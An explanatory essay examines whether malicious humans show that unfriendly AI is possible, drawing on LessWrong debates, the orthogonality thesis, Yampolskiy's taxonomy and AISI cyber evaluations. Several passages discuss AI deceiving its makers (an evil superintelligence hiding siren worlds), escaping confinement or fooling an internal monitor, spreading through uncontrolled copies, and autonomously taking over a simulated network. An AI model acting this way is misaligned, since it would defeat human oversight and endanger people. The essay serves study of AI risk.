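# Does the existence of malicious humans show that an unfriendly AI is possible?

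## The argument and the meanings of "possible"

Human beings are intelligent, and some of them are malicious. According to the human existence argument, this shows that a malicious or otherwise harmful artificial intelligence (AI) is possible. The argument is part of a wider debate about "unfriendly" AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for advanced systems that reliably act on human values, and an unfriendly AI is one whose goals, pursued competently, seriously harm people. For much of that debate nobody had such a machine to examine, so people who took the danger seriously looked for other evidence that one could exist, including the existence of malicious humans.

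A short exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long argued about the risks of AI, contains most of the dispute. It took place in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). Armstrong had asked readers to imagine a superintelligence (an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) that is evil and hides it. Its makers have confined it so that it can only propose future worlds for humans to approve. It designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible on inspection but conceals enormous suffering. Armstrong used the evil AI only as a device to argue that if such a designer is possible, then siren worlds exist among the possible futures, and an unrestricted search through those futures could land on one with no evil AI involved.

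In the comments, a sceptic objected that nobody had discovered anything dangerously unfriendly, or anything that people could not "box" (the site's word for confining an AI so that it cannot act freely on the outside world). Another commenter replied that many humans are difficult to box, that not all humans are friendly, and that an intelligent, charismatic psychopath would be both unfriendly and difficult to box. The sceptic answered that prisons hold most people, and asked how likely an AI is to be psychopathic if nobody designed it that way.

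The two were talking past each other to some extent. The sceptic's opening remark was about "anything" dangerously unfriendly, and if that word is taken literally, a single psychopath is a counterexample. If the sceptic meant machines, the psychopath is relevant only with a further argument connecting humans to machines. By the end, the sceptic was asking about likelihood, which is a different question from whether an example exists. The other commenter had also conceded that psychopaths are too rare and too incompetent to have done more damage than they have.

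### Two forms of the argument

Neither commenter spelled out the step from humans to machines. There are two natural ways to do it. One is an analogy:

1. Humans are intelligent agents: they have goals and plan how to reach them.
2. Some humans are malicious.
3. An advanced AI would also be an intelligent agent.
4. What is true of some intelligent agents may be true of others, unless a relevant difference stands in the way.
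5. So an advanced AI may be malicious.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which could mislead. Some intelligent agents get hungry, yet nobody expects a computer to, because hunger belongs to bodies that live on food. A critic can hold that malice, like hunger, comes from being a certain kind of animal.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a related objection when a correspondent asked him about psychopathic killer robots. He thought the question assumed that an AI would be understandable in human categories such as "empathetic" and "psychopathic", and he saw no reason to assume this unless somebody had programmed the AI to act like a human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, in which the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny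 Hill are close neighbours. This supports the objection, because an AI could be far from both of them, and facts about human character would then be weak evidence about what the AI would be like.

Aaronson himself limited the objection, though. He found a psychopathic robot no harder to imagine than an empathetic one if somebody did program it to act like a human. The analogy also shows, without relying on premise 4, that intelligence as such does not exclude malice, because malicious humans are intelligent.

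The other form is deductive, and resemblance plays no part in it:

1. Malicious humans exist.
2. A human being is a physical system, and a human's malice consists in how that system works.
3. Whatever one physical system does, people could in principle build another physical system to do.
4. So people could in principle build a system that does what a malicious human does.
5. Such a system would be a malicious AI.

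The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Someone who believes that human choices come from an immaterial soul will reject premise 2. Premise 3 is also open to doubt, since a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest food, and perhaps a computer model of a murderer doesn't hate anyone. But this doubt makes little difference to the danger, because a machine that chooses the same words and movements as a murderer does the same damage whatever it feels.

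A commenter on Armstrong's *Siren worlds* used a version of premises 2 and 3 to support a more hopeful view, that teaching an AI the meaning of "liberty" would be a fairly small problem. The commenter appealed to the common opinion on the site that a Turing machine can model the human brain. (A Turing machine is an abstract computer that can carry out any computation a program can specify.) If it can, then a machine can in theory do whatever people do when they judge that something counts as liberty, although the commenter granted that nobody yet knew how to make one do it. The same reasoning applies to whatever people do when they plan a murder or act kindly, so the deductive form of the argument establishes the possibility of a friendly AI on the same terms as an unfriendly one. Armstrong has elsewhere extended this line of thought from malicious humans to the whole range of human motives.

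Both forms also help answer a complaint from the same thread. The complaint is that the AI people fear seems to need both the eloquence of a machine that could pass for human in conversation and the single-mindedness of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, and that nobody has shown the two are compatible. Two properties can each be possible while their combination is not. A successful con artist shows that persuasiveness and harmful goals can coexist, at least at the human level.

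### Unfriendly, malicious and indifferent

"Unfriendly" is a technical term that has little to do with manner, so a charming AI might still be unfriendly. The term also excludes accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist because its camera failed. Someone in the 2014 thread pointed out that an AI connected to a car can be dangerous in every way that a human driver can, and was told that this is mere failure to function, whereas unfriendly AI is worrying because it would pursue the wrong goals very competently.

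An unfriendly AI could be malicious or indifferent. A malicious agent wants others to be harmed, or knowingly harms them for its own ends. A robber who beats a shopkeeper to get the code for the safe is malicious even if he takes no pleasure in it, because the beating is part of his plan. An indifferent agent gives no weight to people's welfare and harms them as a side effect. A developer who drains a marsh without ever thinking about the families who fish there is indifferent, since his plan would be the same if they did not exist. The distinction is less clear when an agent foresees the harm and goes ahead anyway. Armstrong relied on roughly this distinction when he specified that his imagined AI was "actually evil", and not just badly programmed or "lethally indifferent".

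The argument starts from malice, while much of the concern about AI is about indifference. Bostrom's examples of what an AI might ultimately want are to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate the decimal places of pi forever, or to maximise the number of paperclips that will ever exist. None of these goals involves people. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values. A proof that a machine could be cruel therefore covers a rather special case. The psychopath is still a better example than the sadist, since psychopaths are dangerous partly because they lack concern for other people, as an indifferent machine would.

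Bostrom's examples illustrate a general claim that he named the orthogonality thesis: an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means perpendicular. If we draw intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

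Malicious humans occupy a few points on this graph, all within the human range of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about the entire graph, including the region far above human intelligence, so the existence of malicious humans falls well short of proving it on its own. But the argument does not need the thesis, because a malicious AI is possible if a machine can occupy even one point with a harmful goal.

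### Four kinds of possibility

The word "could" has at least four meanings in the claim that there could be a machine that wants to kill its owner. The evidence for the claim is much stronger under some of these meanings than under others.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A machine that wants to kill its owner is therefore logically possible, while a machine that wants to kill its owner and has no wants is not. If a critic insisted that machines by definition cannot want anything, we could call the state something else, but the machine would still choose whatever actions it expects to end in the owner's death. The points on Bostrom's graph represent logically possible agents.

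Something is physically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone could build it. A machine that kills its owner with a faster-than-light signal is logically possible but, as far as physicists know, physically impossible. Malicious humans are most useful as evidence of physical possibility. A servant who wants to kill his employer is made of ordinary matter, which obeys the same laws as everything else, so the laws of nature permit at least one arrangement of matter that wants to kill. The deductive form of the argument extends this conclusion to arrangements that somebody has built.

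Practical possibility is narrower still. Something is practically possible if people could build it with methods they have or may come to have. An exact artificial copy of a murderer's brain may break no law of physics, but an engineer can't learn how to make one from the fact that murderers exist. Bostrom made a similar distinction in a footnote. He wrote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. His caution applies both to a machine meant to kill and to one meant to reliably protect its owner, since either may be hard to build on purpose. The sceptic of 2014, however, asked about an AI that nobody designed to be psychopathic. Whether people could build such a machine by accident depends on what engineers' methods produce when the engineers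 are aiming at something else.

Something is epistemically possible for a person if what that person knows does not rule it out. Suppose the owner of a household robot hears it moving about downstairs at night and knows nothing about its software. For him, it is possible that the robot wants to kill him. The engineer who wrote the software knows that it only maps floors and avoids furniture, so she can rule this out. The other three kinds of possibility are nested, since whatever is practically possible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. Epistemic possibility does not fit this ordering. A mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true may regard its truth as possible even though it is necessarily false.

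All four senses of "possible" differ from probability. The chance that a household robot sold in the next ten years will want to kill its owner might be one in a billion or one in five, and the event would be possible in all four senses either way. In a reply to Yudkowsky on the economics website Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that, taken literally, there is a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios whatever the circumstances, and he wished that Yudkowsky had given a probability with a time frame. That AI is "not automatically nice" also struck him as a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, and humanity certainly is not. He wanted the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which he found plausible.

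Some defenders of the worry have accepted this standard. When a commenter under Armstrong's *Siren worlds* asked whether the claim was that a superintelligent AI will probably be dangerous or only that it might be, a respondent answered that the probability is too high to ignore and that nothing had ever brought their own estimate below 20%. The human existence argument provides no such estimate, and counting psychopaths among humans would not provide one either. A later dialogue, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), gives a good reason. An optimist in the dialogue remarks that there is no reason to expect a randomly picked mind to be a ruthless sociopath. The narrator agrees that this is a strange and specific thing to expect, and then asks how anyone would pick a mind at random. AI algorithms include route-finding procedures, game-playing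 programs and language models, and they differ from one another far more than humans do, so the proportion of psychopaths among humans can't be used to estimate the proportion among AIs.

### Where the two sides part

Once the terms are defined, much of the disagreement is over four questions, one of which is about capability. Prisons hold most violent people, and a human murderer has roughly the same abilities as the people who try to stop him. It is unclear how much his existence shows about a machine whose abilities might be far greater or far less.

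The sides also disagree about how intelligence affects goals. Some philosophers hold that a truly rational agent would be benevolent. The existence of malicious humans does not refute this view, because no human is perfectly rational, and a mind much more intelligent than ours might see reasons for decency that a clever criminal misses. According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence need not make a mind benevolent.

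The sceptic's question about psychopathy that nobody designed also raises the issue of where an AI's goals come from. Human malice has a history in evolution, upbringing and injury, and an AI has no such history unless its makers copy a human or train it on what humans have done. Facts about criminals can only partly answer whether some other route leads to similar goals, or to indifferent ones that do as much harm, because the answer also depends on how people make AI systems.

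The remaining disagreement is over what should count as "possible". The deductive argument is enough to show that the laws of nature allow a murderous machine, provided one accepts its premises. But someone deciding whether to let a particular system run a power station needs to know whether the methods that produced it could have given it harmful goals, and how often they do.

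## The case that an AI could have any goal a human has had

The most ambitious version of the human existence argument covers every goal a human has ever had, malicious or not. Armstrong made this argument in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) as part of a defence of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The defence covers ideal agents that exist only in theory, then human-level AI, then superintelligence, and the argument from humans belongs to the second stage. Armstrong argued that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can build one with a goal similar to any that a person has had, even if the goal is cruel or only one person has ever had it.

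He defined a human-level AI as one that does any task, or at least any task someone can do over the internet, at least as well as an average person would. To show how varied human goals are, he listed saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists, foot fetishists and "self-cannibals", along with the crowds who used to enjoy public torture and executions. He thought that even a shelf of biographies would understate the variety, because most famous people are those whose societies allowed them to rise.

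Armstrong did not need human examples for some AI designs. In a standard model of rational choice, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. If programmers write this function as a separate part of an AI, they can replace it without changing the planning, so the same machine could run a hospital or poison the patients. But neural networks, programs bred by artificial evolution, and humans have no such separate part. Armstrong turned to human motives to cover these harder cases.

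### Assumptions and exclusions

Armstrong assumed that human-level AI is possible, because the thesis would otherwise have no useful content. He therefore offers no argument to someone who thinks that no machine could ever match an average person in every area.

He also assumed that a human being can be viewed as an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure, with an element of chance, that a computer could carry out. He reasoned that every law of nature is of this kind, with no known exceptions in humans or anything else. He called the assumption useful for comparing humans with machines but not vital. It does seem unnecessary for the parts of his argument about new designs, but the part about copied brains seems to need it. If no computer could carry out the workings of a mind, no computer could run a copy of that mind.

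He defined goals broadly. An agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. If a household robot's owner ends up dead whether he locks the kitchen, moves house or hires a guard, then his death is one of the robot's goals, even if the robot doesn't hate him.

Armstrong conceded that the orthogonality thesis is false taken literally, and he excluded two kinds of goal. The first kind is too complicated to use. An agent cannot function if describing its goal would take up five planets, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. The second kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. Bostrom had allowed for similar exceptions, and Armstrong added that it is hard to see how an agent with a goal of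 the second kind could have become intelligent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopaedia-style article, also excludes the odder goal of making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing them.

These exclusions barely weaken the human existence argument. Any goal that a person has had was simple enough for a human mind to hold. Some people do want to dull their own minds, and a man who drinks for this reason has an excluded goal, but that goal is not what worries people about AI. The goal of killing a rival is not excluded, because it is not very complicated and has nothing to do with the killer's own intelligence.

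In 2012 Armstrong posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* on LessWrong for comments. In it he set out to show that people could construct human-level AIs with more or less any final goal. In the published version he argued more cautiously that there is "extremely little constraint" on those goals. He added that his results do not prove the orthogonality thesis for agents that people could actually build, though they make it more likely.

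*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the newer wording as easy to misread. Armstrong probably meant that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any set of motives, but a reader may take him to mean that all sets are about equally likely. His examples of human motives support only the claim about what is possible. Somebody once wanted to eat part of his own body, but that does not make it likely that any AI will want something similar.

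### Copying a murderer

The argument is strongest when the AI is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Suppose that a woman has murdered two husbands for their money and is planning to murder a third, and that engineers copy her brain. By definition, the emulation goes on planning the murder. It is also a computer program that people made, so the engineers have built an AI with a murderer's goals.

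Emulation avoids the weak point of the argument by analogy, which is that malice, like hunger, may belong only to a certain kind of animal. An emulation inherits whatever made the original person malicious. If childhood beatings or a head injury made a woman callous, a copy of her brain would include those effects. Even hunger would carry over, at least at first, because a faithful copy of a starving man would beg for food despite having no stomach.

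The deduction covers only copies of human brains. We can infer little from an emulated murderer about a program that engineers have designed from scratch, which may have nothing in common with her. The deduction also depends on emulation being feasible, which means engineers would have to record a brain in enough detail and run the result on a computer. Armstrong cited a 2008 "roadmap" for this by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, but his argument treated emulation as just one form that AI could take. If emulation breaks no law of nature but nobody ever manages it, the copied murderer is physically possible but not practically possible. A partial success might not be enough either, since a copy could preserve her memories and her way of speaking but lose whatever made her willing to kill.

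For designs other than emulation, Armstrong gave looser reasons. Evolution produced humans, so a similar process can produce human-like agents. Human minds are engineers' only real model of general intelligence, so engineers will probably make AI as human-like as they can. And human goals are the easiest for people to understand, so they are the easiest to try to implement. The point about evolution is good evidence that human-like agents are possible, but it doesn't show how to produce a particular person's goals. The point about ease is doubtful. People understand revenge because they have felt it, but that doesn't much help a programmer define it, and Bostrom expected a goal like making paperclips to be easier to build into an AI than human-like values.

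An emulation could also be malicious without anyone intending it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, listed this among the mistakes that could produce a dangerous AI. In this scenario, well-meaning developers upload the brain of a person they have not vetted, and the emulation has that person's greed and envy but much more power. This partly answers the sceptic of 2014, who asked about psychopathy that nobody designed. Yampolskiy thought such a project would most likely produce a system with amplified human vices. He supported this with Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt. The saying may well apply to emulations, since they would behave like people, but it is slim evidence for a prediction.

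### Beyond the human range

Before he wrote the paper, Armstrong asked LessWrong readers for ideas in a thread called *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. There the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that emulations would have motives much like those of existing humans, apart from random drift or corruption. An emulation that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips seemed impossible to him. This is a serious limitation, because the argument from emulations then leaves out indifferent machines with simple, inhuman goals. In the paper, Armstrong proposes several ways to get from human goals to stranger ones.

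The most modest method is to strengthen a motive that somebody already has. Human goals change with experience, and if an AI's goals change in the same way, its makers could reward it for going further and further in one direction. Armstrong's example was a saint rewarded for ever more saintly behaviour. The same treatment could presumably turn a copy of a petty bully into something crueller than any bully in history. If the AIs were fast enough, people could also run societies of them under different social and evolutionary pressures and see what goals emerged. All this assumes little beyond what parents, armies and gangs already do to people, but the results would still be exaggerated human motives.

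Replacing the object of a motive is more radical. Armstrong imagined a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poorer countries but never meets the people she saves and has no wish to. Engineers then replace her goal of saving lives with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". The resulting mind is as determined and resourceful as the charity worker but has no interest in people. If such a replacement is possible, a kind human's mind could be turned into an indifferent AI without being malicious at any stage.

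Armstrong called this more speculative, and Wei Dai's objection is strongest here. The charity worker may plan well partly because she can picture a feverish child and guess what the mother will do. In that case her goal is not stored in one place, and engineers who removed it would also damage her planning. Armstrong presumably chose someone with no wish for contact because her goal is already rather abstract, but that doesn't show that anyone could replace it without damaging her planning.

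Another proposal relies on the fact that people do many more kinds of things as a means to an end than for their own sake. They fill in papers, assemble cars and bomb villages. Someone with a gun to his head might work hard at almost any task, though his final goal is only to avoid being shot, and the threat doesn't change his intelligence. Armstrong suggested building a single AI with two parts, a gunman and a victim. The gunman measures progress towards a target, which is all it needs intelligence for, and punishes or erases the victim if there is too little. The victim is a human-level AI that wants above all to survive, but it need not resemble a human in any other way. The AI as a whole pursues the target from many different starting positions, so by Armstrong's definition the target is one of its goals.

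He compared this arrangement to paid work, since some people have designed weapons or organised the logistics of genocides for money. He also expected that a victim at all like a human would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. The AI would then no longer need the gunman.

But hostages also look for ways to escape. A hostage that wants only to survive will do the work only while that is the safest course. If it finds a way to disable the gun, or to fool the part that measures progress, it has no reason to continue. The arrangement is therefore more convincing for an AI of roughly human ability than for one much cleverer than its internal gunman.

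Armstrong's most malicious invention is the "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart the plans and goals of one particular agent. Vengeful people come close to this. Armstrong imagined an avenger who would ruin his enemy's country even after the enemy had died, because the enemy would not have wanted it. An anti-agent would not need any unusual kind of understanding, because it would have to work out what its victim wants, just as a devoted assistant has to work out what its employer wants.

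Most human grudges have limits, because the avenger gets tired, fears prison or wants to see his children. An anti-agent has no other wishes, so nothing could distract it and nobody could buy it off. To turn a human avenger into an anti-agent, engineers would have to remove all his other goals, and it is uncertain whether a human-like mind would still work without them.

Armstrong also mentioned cruder methods, such as introducing random errors into an AI and improving the result, or merging two agents into one that pursues a compromise between their goals. He concluded that procedures like these could "nearly certainly" produce a human-level AI with any goal that humans can comprehend, though perhaps not with every possible goal. This seems overconfident for procedures that edit an AI's goals. But the example of the copied murderer doesn't depend on any of these proposals, so someone who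 rejects them all can still accept it.

### Harm as an end and harm as a means

A commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* accepted Armstrong's basic point but thought that two of the human motives he listed were not really final goals. Many people with strong fetishes would be perfectly happy without them, the commenter argued, and some serial killers hate the compulsion that drives them. The reply was that this was an existence argument, so it hardly matters if some people turn out not to be examples.

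The reply is correct, provided that at least one good example remains. One person who wants harm for its own sake is enough to show that this is possible, however many others are cruel out of greed or fear. The natural candidate is a sadist who torments people even when he gains nothing by it, but a critic can say that he gains pleasure and that cruelty is only his means to it. Another commenter on the draft asked more generally how diverse human motivation is, and whether some version of the "pleasure principle" might be correct. If everyone ultimately wants only pleasure, Armstrong's vast range of goals consists mostly of means to it. A better example may be a man who arranges for his enemy to be ruined after his own death, when he can't enjoy it, although a defender of the pleasure principle could answer that he enjoys the prospect.

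One participant in the same discussion took the more radical view that humans do not have goals at all, in the strict sense of a well-defined ranking of outcomes that guides their decisions. On this view, humans instead have tendencies to behave in certain ways and vague values that they express in words.

These doubts reduce the variety of final goals that Armstrong can claim for humans, but they do much less to rule out a malicious AI. A copy of a contract killer would be malicious even if the killer only wanted the money, just as a robber is. A copy of a killer who hates his compulsion would still have the compulsion. If the arrangement with the internal gunman works, engineers could give an AI a final goal that humans have only had as a means to something else.

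The difference between ends and means affects how people could stop such an AI. A copied contract killer would give up if somebody outbid his client, but a copied avenger might refuse any sum. The killer who hates his compulsion might remove it if he could edit his own mind, which an emulation with access to its own code may be able to do.

### Malicious makers

Malicious humans can also build a harmful AI themselves. In a comment on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, TheAncientGeek remarked that everyone already knew people could build unfriendly AIs if they wanted to. For him the open question was whether an AI that its makers believe to be friendly or neutral will turn on them. According to Yampolskiy, most work on AI safety in 2015 was likewise about systems that are dangerous because of poor design, but he thought systems designed to be dangerous were the more important problem.

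Yampolskiy classified dangerous AI by whether it becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause is a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings or its changes to itself. He noted that critics of AI safety research say the predicted dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear in real systems. This criticism may hold for accidents, but it does not apply to a system built to be dangerous, because there the danger is the purpose of the design. He considered deliberate harm the worst case, since a malicious designer can include on purpose any fault that other designers introduce by mistake. This is a reason to think that deliberately harmful AI could be very bad, but not that it will be common. Far fewer people may be trying to build a murderous machine than are trying to build a useful one and getting it wrong.

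Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, compared harmful AI with computer viruses, and expected that people would create both on purpose. They listed those who might want to create hazardous AI, including militaries and governments seeking dominance, corporations trying to destroy their competitors, criminals who want a machine to take risks for them, doomsday cults, and psychopaths who want to be remembered in history. In the 2014 exchange, the psychopath was an example of what an AI might be like, but here he is the programmer, and the AI doesn't have to resemble him.

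Not everyone who builds a harmful AI needs to be malicious. The same list includes people so eager to prove AI safe that they ignore caution. Yampolskiy also pointed out that people in the West might consider an AI malevolent if the Islamic State had built it to enforce Sharia law, and that the Islamic State might say the same of a Western AI built to enforce liberal democracy. Malicious makers are simply the clearest case, and the argument from their existence is short:

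1. Some people want to harm others, or are willing to harm them for gain.
2. People can build, or will be able to build, AI systems that pursue the goals their makers choose.
3. Some of the people who can do this may be among those who want to cause harm.
4. So people could build AI systems with harmful goals.

This argument requires only that a malicious maker can affect what the machine does, so none of its premises compares a human mind with a machine's. The argument by analogy, by contrast, requires an AI to resemble a human in whatever respects matter for malice, and the argument from emulation requires it to be a copy of one. Someone who believes that human malice comes from an immaterial soul can accept the argument from a malicious maker, because the machine itself need not be malicious and only the programmer needs a soul. Yampolskiy quoted the philosopher John Searle, who is best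 known for arguing that running a program does not by itself give a computer any understanding. Searle nevertheless found it easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight".

The AI also doesn't have to share its maker's attitude to the victims. An executive who maliciously wants to ruin a rival firm could build an AI that has no malice toward the rival and cares only about market share.

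The doubtful premise is that makers can choose an AI's goals. If they can do so precisely, a malicious maker can choose harmful ones. Armstrong used such makers to argue that superintelligences would not all converge on similar goals, since designers with immoral aims would do everything they could to keep their AI from becoming moral. If makers cannot control the goals, a malicious maker may get a machine that is useless to him, but well-meaning makers cannot count on getting a safe one either. Destructive aims may also require less precision than helpful ones, since a cult that wants to end the world can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

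Building a harmful AI is also different from misusing a harmless one. If a fraudster asks an ordinary chatbot to write letters to pensioners, the harmful goal is his, and the chatbot may not be unfriendly. But if he builds a program that finds lonely pensioners and empties their accounts by itself, the program has a harmful goal that it would keep pursuing after his death. Only this program is an unfriendly AI, and even it would not satisfy the sceptic of 2014, because somebody designed it to do harm.

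## What dangerous humans show about dangerous capabilities

A copy of a murderer's mind would have the murderer's abilities as well as the motives. A critic can therefore accept that a malicious machine is possible and still doubt that it would be much of a threat, because people already deal with malicious agents of human ability. Such people can be arrested and imprisoned, and they eventually die. If their plans are ambitious, they need helpers, who may refuse, make mistakes or inform on them. Most violent criminals harm a handful of people at most. On this view, the existence of malicious humans proves only that malice is possible in agents whom the rest of humanity can usually contain.

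### Prisons

Prisons, which the sceptic of 2014 relied on, mostly hold people who have already hurt someone and been caught. The English family doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients for more than twenty years before police arrested him in 1998. Prison then held him easily, but a public inquiry later identified 215 people he had already killed.

Criminals like Shipman may be the right ones to compare with an AI. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people diagnosed with conditions such as psychopathy are probably not the most dangerous, because doctors usually make the diagnosis only after a crime or some other obvious trouble. A callous person who can control his impulses has no reason to see a therapist and can benefit from seeming kind. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries. If the essay is right,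 prisoners are easy to hold partly because the cleverest wrongdoers are not among them.

Containing an AI also differs from containing a person. It is easier in some ways, because the makers of a program can pause it, examine its records or delete it without a trial. But an AI, unlike a prisoner, has to be useful. Companies build AI systems to answer customers, write software and manage money, which requires access to customers, software and money. A program on a disconnected computer is about as safe as a prisoner in a cell, but it often can't do the work it was built for. Prisons show that people can contain a human-level agent when they know it is dangerous and want nothing from it. The developers of an AI want it to do useful work, and they may not know that it is dangerous.

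### A wealthy cult and a dictator

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo seems to confirm that malicious people do limited damage. By the mid-1990s it had roughly ten thousand followers in Japan and more in Russia. Most estimates put its wealth at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and its members included trained scientists and engineers. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming, and the group hoped to kill huge numbers of people and take over Japan. Its poison gas attack on Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen and injured thousands. Police arrested Asahara within two months of the subway attack, and Japan executed him in 2018.

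Shipman, with no organisation, killed about ten times as many people as Aum did in those two attacks. Aum had malice, money, training and plenty of helpers, but it lacked the competence to do harm on the scale it wanted. It was also in a hurry, because it expected a police raid. Aum's failure helps the critic, since it suggests that killing millions is hard even for a rich group of educated people who want to do it. But if the group failed for lack of skill, an AI that was better than Aum's scientists at the work they got wrong might have succeeded with the same resources.

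Joseph Stalin did harm on a much larger scale. In 1937 and 1938 alone, the Soviet political police shot nearly 700,000 people, many of them to fill regional quotas that the leadership in Moscow had approved. According to *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. But he could have killed only a tiny fraction of them himself. He relied on policemen to make the arrests, clerks to type the lists and neighbours to inform. Most of these helpers were probably neither sadists nor psychopaths. Some believed in the cause, and many were afraid.

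People disagree about how much a dictator's character contributes to such a catastrophe. The essay concedes that political instability or extremist ideology may matter more, and that a correlation between malevolent rulers and mass death does not show that malevolence caused the deaths. But it argues that personality can still make a substantial difference in an autocracy, since Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain also rose within autocratic systems and used their power fairly well. Either answer weakens a simple inference from malicious humans to catastrophic AI. If the system was mainly responsible, Stalin's malice explains little of the death toll, and if his character was decisive, it was because an enormous number of people carried out his orders.

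A defender of the human existence argument can fairly point out that Stalin had no superhuman abilities, so an AI of human ability that controlled a state might do as much harm as he did. But we can't learn from Stalin's mind how an AI would gain that control. He spent decades rising through a party, and people obeyed him partly because of the office he held. An AI would have to work through a human figurehead, win or buy the loyalty of many people, or find a way to do without them.

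### Copying and speed

Even Stalin's power ended when he died in 1953, and his successors soon began to release prisoners. The usual reply to the containment objection is that an AI need not share such limits. A program doesn't age, and it may work much faster than a person. It can also run on many computers at once, so locking up one copy does not stop the others. Aum had to recruit its scientists and Stalin had to frighten or inspire his policemen, whereas an AI might get helpers by running more copies of itself.

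This reply is plausible, but it adds a good deal to the original argument. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. A machine could have a malicious human's goals.
2. It could also match a capable human at the tasks that serious harm requires.
3. Many fast copies of it could run at once, out of reach of anyone who wanted to stop them.
4. The copies would work together.
5. So the machine could do far more harm than a malicious human.

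The existence of malicious humans supports premise 1 and, if the machine is a copied brain, premise 2. It provides no evidence for premises 3 and 4, because no human has ever run on two computers or at ten times normal speed.

The evidence for premise 3 comes from software. Some companies publish the "weights" of their AI models, the numbers that training produces, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* says that users can then remove the safeguards, share copies freely and run the model on private machines beyond anyone's control. It also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, in which open models matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had reached only four to seven months earlier. Once thousands of strangers have copies of a program, nobody can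 confine it as they could a human criminal. But copies need computers and electricity, and the most capable models run in data centres whose owners can switch them off. A malicious program that had to rent or steal its hardware might be fairly easy to find.

Premise 4 is less secure than it looks. If engineers made a thousand emulations of the woman who murdered her husbands for money, each would want the money for herself and know that the others would kill for it. A thousand copies of Stalin would presumably try to purge one another. Copies have more reason to cooperate if their goal does not refer to themselves. If a machine's only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, it doesn't matter which copy makes them. Copying may therefore add more to the power of an indifferent machine than to that of a selfish, human-like one. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that exposes one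 would probably expose them all.

Speed has limits too. A robot burglar that thinks a thousand times faster than a human still has to wait for the family to go on holiday. Speed should help most with work done through code or conversation, and researchers have compared AI with skilled humans at both. Their results are evidence about premise 2 that does not depend on copying a brain.

### Breaking into computer networks

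AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimated would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

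Computing power also matters. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven earlier models on the same network and on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose steadily each time the researchers multiplied the computing power available for an attempt, with no sign of a plateau. Someone with more computers could therefore run both more and better AI attackers.

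But The Last Ones was an easy target. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

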